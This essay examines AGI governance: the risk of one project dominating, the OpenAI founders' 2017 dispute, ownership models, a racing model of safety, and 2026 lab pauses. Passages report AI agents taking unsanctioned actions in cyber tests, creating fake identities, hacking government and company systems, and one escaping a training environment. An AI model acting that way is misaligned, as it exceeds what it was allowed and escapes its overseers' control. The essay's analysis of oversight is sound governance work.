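Some critics compare a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who uses it. The comparison can hold even if the AGI itself is not evil. People behave decently partly because they depend on others of roughly equal power, who can criticise them, refuse to help or walk away. Someone who commands the only AGI no longer needs anyone's cooperation and can ignore such pressure. The project would also attract people who want power, so its founders' good character might not protect it for long.

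Even if the owner remained kind, everyone else would still live at the owner's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could still interfere. If Pettit is right, a benevolent owner of the only AGI would wrong people even without harming them.

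A supporter of a single AGI could answer that domination by a kind owner is better than extinction. This holds if those are the only options, but an owner has an obvious interest in believing that they are. People who think they are saving the world can use safety to excuse a great deal. An international coalition whose citizens had approved the project would be more legitimate than a company acting alone, but that approval would be hard to win while AI was advancing quickly.

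### The quarrel among OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders argued about these questions in 2017, when the organisation was a small nonprofit. They had concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars of computing power, and agreed to create a company to raise the money from investors. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), Elon Musk wanted to be the company's chief executive, own most of its shares and control its board, at least at first. He said he needed the largest share because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion.

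In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk described a more limited plan. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to perhaps sixteen members, and he would appoint four of them. He wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against him and his allies, "we should probably lose".

Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, rejected the plan on 20 September 2017, telling Musk that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but his behaviour in the negotiations had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear and thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator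 if he chose.

Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. A threat to resign can restrain a chief executive who needs the staff, but it becomes less effective as the work nears completion.

Musk ended the discussions that day and left the board in February 2018. Sam Altman testified at a trial in 2026 that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early years (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

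Most of this evidence comes from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit, but in the emails Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motive. The trial did not settle who was right about OpenAI's purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late.

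OpenAI's later history shows how weak a formal check can be. In 2023 its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Former directors testified that their reasons included his "resistance to board oversight". Employees protested, and he returned five days later. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could not function without its staff. If an AGI could have done their work, the staff might have had no such influence, whether they sided with Altman or the board.

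### What would enforce the checks

Defenders of a single AGI can reply that control of it could be shared, since a singleton can be as pluralist as a democracy. Bostrom therefore sees no contradiction in wanting a singleton while opposing its capture by a small group. He is right, but this leaves open how to prevent such a capture.

Several AGIs could still be under common control, because their owners might be allies or one government might command them all. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes the power the US government has over private arms manufacturers. It is their main customer, decides which of their employees may see classified information, and can legally require them to fill its orders first in an emergency. The government could therefore control five separate AGI companies based in the United States during a war.

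A public AGI project may be safer than a company's because voters, courts and a legislature can hold a government to account, but secrecy could weaken that oversight. When the United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An AGI project would have similar reasons for secrecy, including the need to prevent theft.

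Every outside check on an AGI project needs someone who can enforce it. A court relies on the police and ultimately the army, so its rulings would have little force against a project that could defeat both. A legislature can cut off public money, but that matters less once the project earns its own. Auditors can miss what a much more capable AI hides from them, and if they find a problem, they can only report it to someone with the power to act.

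Forethought considers competition more reliable than rules because it doesn't depend on the project's consent as rules do. A single project could promise to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could withdraw that promise at any time. A company with rivals would lose customers if it did the same. Competition stops working as a check, however, if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs customers.

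Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. They still think safeguards would help, because several parties would have to agree to remove some of them, and because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never think of doing so. Nobody yet knows who will lead the field, so even ambitious people have a reason to accept limits that would also bind their rivals. That reason weakens as a winner emerges, so the limits have to be set before then.

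A safeguard built into the AGI itself is the most likely to keep pace with it. If the AGI truly put the law above its owner, no outside force would be needed to restrain the owner. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AIs to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the project orders it. They also want several people to approve sensitive changes to a model, so that no one can secretly train the refusals away.

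Requiring the AGI to obey the law turns much of the political problem back into a control problem, because engineers would have to make its obedience reliable and prove that nobody had tampered with it. It also gives people more reason to seek control over the law. A president with a loyal majority in the legislature could get an act passed that made almost any order legal, and a law-abiding AGI would then carry out the president's orders.

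### Sharing ownership of the leading project

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model to spread control of AGI before it arrives. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles his model.

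In the single-company version, the American government might help an "AGI Corp" stay ahead by subsidising it, letting it buy up its competitors and restricting their access to advanced chips. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom hopes that rich and influential investors everywhere would then defend the company's property rights. Countries with a share in its success would also have less reason to sabotage or race against it.

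A small shareholder can control a company if some shares carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. If the public held a million class A shares and there were no class B shares, someone with 1,001 class C shares could outvote them all while owning about 0.1% of the company. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests giving class C shares to founders, which could recreate the problem that divided OpenAI.

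Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the global figure would be about 0.96, since Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, which is slightly more equal.

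The investment model would include more countries than the national project, but it could give a small elite more power. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so they would own about half of a company whose shares were distributed in the same way. In the national project, every American would have the same stake, so no group making up 1% of the world's population could hold more than about 24%.

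Bostrom suggests protecting investors from the host government by placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries a cryptographic key each. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the American data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut them down.

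The same device could protect the public from the company without anyone having to overpower the AGI. It would work only if nobody could remove it and the AGI could not copy itself to computers elsewhere. If the threshold for stopping the machines is too low, a few countries can use the threat for blackmail, but if too many have to agree, they may act too late.

Bostrom compares his model with three others, each based on a real organisation.

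| Model | What it copies | Who would own the AGI project | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The American atomic bomb project | One government | Its taxpayers |
| CERN | The European particle physics laboratory | Several governments jointly | Their taxpayers |
| Intelsat | An intergovernmental satellite network | Governments, with votes largely in proportion to investment and use | The member governments, which expect a return |
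| Open global investment | A multinational company | Shareholders around the world | Private investors and public funds |

A project like CERN would be fairer than one owned by a single country, and great powers might find it more acceptable. But Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from many countries could keep its secrets or work as fast as a company. Intelsat gave investors a financial return while limiting the strongest members, partly through a second chamber in which each country had one vote. Governments might consider a body like Intelsat more legitimate than a foreign company, and they could more easily shield their profits from American taxes. However, a treaty would take much longer to negotiate than a share sale, and governments would have to raise enormous sums.

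None of the four projects would stop anyone from building a rival AGI. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by setting up their own network, Intersputnik. Governments would have to ban or obstruct the other AGI projects for any of these to become the only one. In 2025, Bostrom thought there was only a remote chance that the United States and China would both give up their own efforts for a joint one.

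He argues for open investment mainly because it could begin at once, under property laws that people already understand and trust. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence and admits that regulation would fall behind if AI advanced very quickly. Much would then depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. Shareholders could still vote to replace those people, but they would need a court to enforce the vote, and by then the company might be too powerful for the court to compel.

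## How rivalry between developers affects the care they take

Shareholders and courts can restrain a developer only before it builds a dangerous AGI. Until then, its rivals partly determine how careful it is. In a *race to the bottom*, competitors cut back on safety because developers that take more care fall behind. But competition can also reward care if customers, staff or governments prefer the safer developer.

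### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of how competition to build the first AGI can lead teams to take fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AGI. That team's AGI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

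A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins as long as the AGI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. Three steps then give the leader's level of safety:

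1. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − *D*.
2. If it overtakes, it expects to gain about *s* − *D*, the chance that its AGI is safe. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

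The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

When *e* is 1, the runner-up gains nothing from the leader's success and would accept almost any risk to win. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is then 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If *e* is 0.4 with the same lead, the leader's safety rises to 0.5, and the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.36 from losing, so it would overtake. The leader cuts its precautions to prevent this, so at equilibrium the runner-up never overtakes.

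### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw the capability of each of *n* teams at random from between 0 and *µ*. A team gains at most one point by abandoning all its precautions, so a high *µ* means that skill matters much more than recklessness. They compare three situations:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Every team chooses a safety of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
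- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The leader chooses *D*/*e*. The average lead is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) as long as *µ* is no greater than *e*.

The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply for some sample values.

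| Enmity and range of capability | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk falls when teams dislike one another less and when skill matters more. Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own, a result that surprised the researchers. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. When each team knows only its own, a weak, reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, which rarely happens if skill varies widely. When teams know everyone's skill,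 even a very strong leader takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

Extra teams usually increase the risk. The main exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *µ* exceeds about 3.8, because the best of five is less likely to be a weak team that takes risks. Armstrong and colleagues write that an extra team always adds danger when no team knows any team's capability, but by their formula the risk can be zero both before and after the extra team joins, as in the last two rows.

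When capabilities are public, an extra team raises the risk on average, but in a particular race it may raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and *e* is 1, so the leader's safety is 0.2. A third team with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. A third team at 0.7 halves the leader's safety to 0.1. A third team at 1.3 becomes the leader with a safety of 0.5, so the risk is lower than before.

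In the model, having a single developer from the start is perfectly safe, because a team without rivals has no reason to cut its precautions and full precautions always work. In reality, a careful developer with plenty of time might still fail to align its AGI, or might succeed and use it to oppress people. The model also assumes that the first AGI decides everything, that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams judge their own risks correctly. It is better evidence that competition makes developers less careful than of how large the effect is.

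### What a close race takes away from the leader

Bostrom describes two options that a leading developer loses when its rivals are close behind, as they may be if developers share their work openly. One is to pause development. Some safety measures may be impossible to build in advance because they depend on the details of the finished system. A developer with a three-month lead will fall behind if it pauses for six months to design and test such a measure.

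The other is the option of accepting a safety measure that makes the AGI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If speed counts as capability, then by the earlier formula for a lead, 2^(L/d), the developer would need a lead of about 6.6 doubling times. That is 86 weeks if capability doubles every 13 weeks and less than seven weeks if it doubles every week. Faster progress therefore lets a given lead offset a larger handicap, but a six-month pause still requires a six-month lead.

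The handicap might be temporary. Bostrom suggests that a leader that was far enough ahead could run a slow, safe AI until researchers found a better method, or use the time to negotiate an agreement that kept unsafe systems off the market. Both possibilities are reasons to want a large lead, but a large lead also makes a developer dangerous if its AGI or its owners have bad aims.

### Competition to be safer

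Forethought gives three reasons why rivalry might lead developers to raise their safety standards. Developers have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems. They may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference.

Customers can judge only some kinds of safety. A company soon notices if an AI assistant deletes its files, and may switch to a rival's. It cannot easily tell whether a model would seize power given the chance, or whether the developer trained the model in an insecure environment. Competition for customers therefore rewards precautions against everyday faults more than those against rare disasters. Some work helps with both, since an AI that follows instructions reliably is more useful and somewhat safer.

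Employees can see more of what a developer does than customers can. A developer that needs scarce researchers, and whose rivals want to hire them, has a strong reason to listen to their worries, though that reason weakens as AI takes over the researchers' work. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left when it paused some of its work in August 2026. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of its researchers would have left without the pause.

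Rivals have an incentive to expose one another's faults but often lack the access to find them. The most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models being tested inside the companies, where competitors could not observe them. Outside organisations uncovered some of the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the AI evaluator Transluce reported in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

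Competition may still have encouraged the companies to accept outside scrutiny. After its own incidents, Anthropic announced an outside review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI went further in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes its programme to give METR, Transluce and two other organisations a secure workspace on its premises. This looks like companies competing to be more careful, but fear of regulation could have produced the same behaviour.

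### Whether a careful project should join

Some people respond to the danger of careless developers by starting a careful one. The objection is that this adds another competitor. Even if its intentions are excellent, it puts pressure on the other developers, and it may build something dangerous itself.

The racing model makes the objection precise. Suppose the only existing team has a capability of 0.6. Without rivals, it takes every precaution. A careful project with a capability of 0.8 then joins and insists on complete safety. If *e* is 1, the first team will cut its safety to just below 0.8, which is enough to win, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 20%. The careful project does far more harm if it compromises in order to win, because its safety then falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

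A newcomer does less harm if the race is already crowded. If a team with a capability of 0.5 is close behind the leader at 0.6, the leader's safety is already only 0.1, and a newcomer that insists on complete safety does not change it. When nobody knows any team's capability and *µ* equals *e*, a third team raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, but an eleventh raises it only from 90% to 91%. The careful newcomer's research may also help whoever wins, and that benefit doesn't shrink as more teams join.

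A project could do safety research without racing, by designing tests and controls for other developers instead of building a frontier model. OpenAI's 2018 Charter rejects this approach on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that influence requires being at the cutting edge. This is partly right, because some faults appear only in the most capable models. However, a project that must stay at the front to have influence must also race its rivals.

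### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic promised in its original safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this unilateral promise on 24 February 2026. The company explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported that an executive also said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

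Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is almost exactly Bostrom's argument about pausing, and the company was in the position he described. It had an interest in blaming its competitors, and Firstpost reported that it also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Dropping a promise to pause is also different from cutting precautions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them. Even so, the decision is good evidence that competition can weaken a commitment before anyone has tested it.

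In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories thought no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect.

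The racing model shows why such an agreement would need enforcement. Suppose again that two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and that *e* is 0.4. If they race, the leader expects 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3. If both agree to complete safety, the leader expects 1 and the runner-up 0.6, so both are better off. But the runner-up could then expect almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement and cutting its safety to just below 0.8. If *e* is 1, the runner-up gains nothing from the agreement even if both teams keep it, so the leader would have to offer it a share of the benefits.

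OpenAI then slowed down on its own. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because its models had broken into Hugging Face and its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. According to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

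OpenAI also accepted a safety measure that reduces performance. It began to monitor models more closely during training and tests, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If capability rose in proportion to computing power and doubled every 13 weeks, that overhead would shorten a developer's lead by about three and a half weeks. This handicap is real but far smaller than Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown.

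On 14 August, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards. But about two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Nolan thought the two companies now seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

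These pauses refute the strongest version of the racing argument, that a developer in a close race can never stop. They are much weaker evidence about long pauses. If capability doubles every 13 weeks, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls about 10% behind a rival that continues. After six months, the rival would be four times as capable. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, and its main competitor was also pausing some training that summer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

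Both companies also acted after their models had already caused trouble. A developer has a stronger selfish reason to stop after an accident that embarrasses it or damages other companies than when it only suspects a future danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Without verification, a rival has to take a company's word that it has stopped, and may learn of the pause only after it is over.

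In late September OpenAI announced another pause after an agent escaped from a training environment, amid disclosures that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. Condon reported that OpenAI intended to resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. Asked about AI that week, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot", although in the racing model a large lead is what allows a leader to slow down safely.

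OpenAI later said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it gave no figure. It made the claim on 30 November while arguing for shared rules, so it had a reason to stress the point. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

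One suggestion is to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had already published its own scores. In the racing model, publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. But no one can enforce a limit on capability without measuring it. Armstrong and colleagues noted a similar conflict, since secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires. Publishing scores is therefore risky unless an enforceable agreement follows.

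### Comparing developers' safety practice

A proper test of the two theories would measure the same precautions at several developers, before and after competition between them intensified. The comparisons available from 2025 and 2026 fall well short of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares developers' written policies, including the conditions under which they would halt development. These policies are promises, and Anthropic's change of policy shows that a developer can quickly drop them.

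Of the 19 unsanctioned actions the AI Security Institute counted, most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count covers the models' behavior and does not show that OpenAI was more careful. It does not adjust for how often each model was at work or how capable it was, and a more capable model has more ways to misbehave. OpenAI's models had also broken into other companies' systems that July. A fair comparison would need the same tests on each developer's models and evidence about each company's internal security and monitoring.

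The evidence is also mixed. Competition contributed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise. But in June the same company released a safer version of its most capable hacking model and described itself as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Both companies tightened their controls after the July incidents. A single year with several public accidents cannot show what the same rivals would do after a long period without any.

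### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise meant to limit racing. It commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

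In the racing model, the leader can take more care if its closest rival withdraws and helps it. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and *e* is 1. The leader's safety is 0.2 because its lead over the runner-up is 0.2. If the runner-up withdraws, the nearest rival is the team at 0.5, and the leader's safety rises to 0.3. It rises further if the former runner-up's help extends the lead. The improvement is small if many other teams are close behind, so one company's promise to withdraw and help improves safety much less than the same promise from all of them.

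OpenAI can also easily avoid the promise, because it decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close to AGI. It could always find fault with a rival, especially after the incidents of 2026, or argue that the condition did not apply because OpenAI itself was ahead. Even an honest board would struggle to judge a rival's chance of success within two years, since the rival would keep its best evidence secret.

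It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional company, lists the promise and the rest of the Charter as having survived the restructuring. But OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that omit the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work.

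OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. In its new principles, OpenAI expects to work with other AGI projects on serious safety problems in some cases. This is a much weaker commitment, because a company can cooperate on safety tests and still release competing models.

There is also a respectable reason to abandon the promise to help the leader finish first: if every developer kept it, they would all help one project, which would have no serious rivals left. In April 2026 Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". The promise conflicts with that view because it would end the race by helping another developer gain that power.

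## What monopoly and free market entry each do for safety

A company that sells the only AGI can afford to spend heavily on safety, but no competitor pushes it to. New entrants bring lower prices, more varied products and outsiders who know enough to criticise the leader. Each entrant also adds another project that might go wrong, and competition reduces the profits that could pay for precautions. Economists have long studied a similar trade-off, but they mostly ask which arrangement gives buyers better and cheaper products. Their answers can change when a product may hurt people who never bought it.

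### Profit, time and the reason to innovate

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that monopoly profit pays for innovation. Bostrom applies the argument to AI and explains that a firm earns nothing from a new idea if everyone can copy it at once. Monopoly therefore makes today's products more expensive but may lead to better ones later. The monopoly need not last long, since copying takes time even when no law prevents it.

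Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month until rivals match it, when competition ends those earnings. A developer whose rivals are six months behind would earn $12 billion, a profit of $2 billion. If its rivals were three months behind, it would lose $4 billion, so it would not develop the model.

Suppose that proper safety tests would delay the release by two months while rivals kept working. A developer with a six-month lead would then earn only $8 billion in sales, for a net loss of $2 billion. With a twelve-month lead, it would earn $20 billion in sales and still make a profit of $10 billion. The longer lead lets the developer afford the tests but gives it no more financial reason to run them, since they cost $4 billion in lost sales in both cases. Only a monopolist with no rival in sight would lose little from the delay, because it could still make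 those sales later.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued, in reply to Schumpeter, that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because its new product replaces one that already earns money. Suppose an AGI earns its owner $6 billion a year, and a better one would earn $10 billion but cost $7 billion a year to develop and run. A newcomer that built the better AGI would make a profit of $3 billion a year. The monopolist would earn only $4 billion more than it does now, which is less than the $7 billion cost, so it would keep selling the old AGI. A monopolist also sells less than competitive firms would, so it must spread the cost of a new technology over fewer sales, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed.

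Arrow acknowledged one possible advantage of monopoly, which is that a monopolist may capture more of an invention's value (quoted in Shapiro, 2012, *Competition and Innovation*). *Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's argument applies to a secure monopolist. If a newcomer were about to launch the better AGI and take the whole market, the monopolist would lose its $6 billion anyway, so it would have as much reason to innovate as the newcomer.

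A monopolist's reluctance to replace its AGI protects people if the new one is more dangerous, but harms them if the new one is safer. A company that found a flaw in its only AGI might keep selling it for years if a repaired version would earn no more. Newcomers can be just as indifferent to harm to non-users. The newcomer would still launch the better AGI for the $3 billion profit even if it did those people an expected $5 billion of harm a year.

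### How free entry can bring in too many firms

In Arrow's example, $6 billion of the newcomer's income used to go to the old AGI's owner. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the *business-stealing effect*. They consider firms that pay a fixed cost to enter, sell identical products and charge more than it costs to supply one more unit. If each firm sells less as others enter, free entry tends to attract more firms than would be best for society. In one of their examples, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best.

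To reconstruct the first of these cases, suppose a unit of AI work costs $2 to supply, each firm pays $1 billion to enter, and the price is $10 minus $1 for every billion units sold. With *n* firms that each choose how much to sell, the price is 2 + 8/(n + 1) dollars and each firm's profit is 64/(n + 1)² − 1 billion dollars. The total benefit in the table is the firms' profit plus the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. The last column subtracts $1 billion per firm for the expected harm to people who are neither buyers nor owners.

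| Firms | Price | Profit per firm | Total benefit without harm | Total benefit with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $15.0 billion | $23.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 2 | $4.67 | $6.1 billion | $26.4 billion | $24.4 billion |
| 3 | $4.00 | $3.0 billion | $27.0 billion | $24.0 billion |
| 7 | $3.00 | $0 | $24.5 billion | $17.5 billion |

Under free entry, firms keep entering until there are seven and profit reaches zero. Seven firms are better than a monopoly if the harm they may cause is ignored, though three would be better still. When the harm is counted, two firms are best, and free entry is worse than monopoly because each firm's expected harm exceeds $250 million, the level at which the two are equally good. Seven firms still enter because none of them pays for the harm, and none has any profit left to spend on preventing it. A monopolist would have $15 billion in profit that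 it could choose to spend on prevention.

The last column assumes that a firm is equally dangerous with or without rivals, but scrutiny from rivals could make each firm safer. If an unwatched monopolist did $5 billion of expected harm and three firms that watched one another did $1 billion each, the total benefit would be $18 billion under monopoly and $24 billion with three firms. But total harm falls only if harm per firm falls faster than the number of firms rises, and the racing model suggests that harm per firm may rise instead.

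Mankiw and Whinston also show that variety can reverse their result. Buyers gain from having different products to choose from, but a new firm cannot charge them for all of that gain, so too few firms may enter. Something similar could hold for safety. An AGI with a different design might lack a flaw that all the others share, yet nobody would pay its developer for this protection. A new developer that copied the leaders' methods would add much less protection.

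One suggested remedy is a tax on entry, such as a licence fee. Charging each firm in the example $1 billion for the harm it was likely to do would reduce the number of entrants from seven to four. This would be hard to do for catastrophes, because nobody knows their probability and no company could pay for one afterwards. A licence that required evidence of safety would address the danger more directly.

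Cheap entry makes the problem worse. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the waste from excess entry disappears as the fixed cost approaches zero, provided that firms behave more competitively as their numbers grow. That is reassuring only if the firms are harmless. If entry cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, 79 firms would enter. They would spend $790 million on entry but do $79 billion of expected harm. The expected harm could be much lower if firms with cheap models are less dangerous than those at the frontier, as they may be.

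### Evidence from banks

Banking researchers have tested whether companies with larger profits to protect take fewer risks. They call the present value of a bank's expected future profits its *franchise value* or *charter value*. Deposit insurance makes this value important because it leaves depositors little reason to withdraw their money from a reckless bank, so the bank's owners can gamble without losing their funding.

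Suppose a bank would earn 5 from safe loans, while risky loans would earn 20 half the time and otherwise ruin it. If the bank fails, a deposit insurer repays the depositors, so the owners lose only a franchise worth *F*. Safe loans are worth 5 + *F* to the owners and risky loans are worth 0.5 × (20 + *F*), so they do better with risky loans if *F* is less than 10. If competition reduced *F* from 20 to 4, the owners would gain by switching from safe loans to risky ones.

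*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested this explanation for the American banking troubles of the 1980s. The 1988 version used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with more valuable franchises took less risk, and argued that growing competition had made franchises less valuable. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) found the same pattern among more than 100 companies from 1986 to 1994. Banks with valuable franchises held more capital and spread their lending more widely, although they were about as willing as others to make risky types of loan.

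In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued that monopoly can make banks riskier through mechanisms that earlier theories had left out. For example, a bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more take bigger risks.

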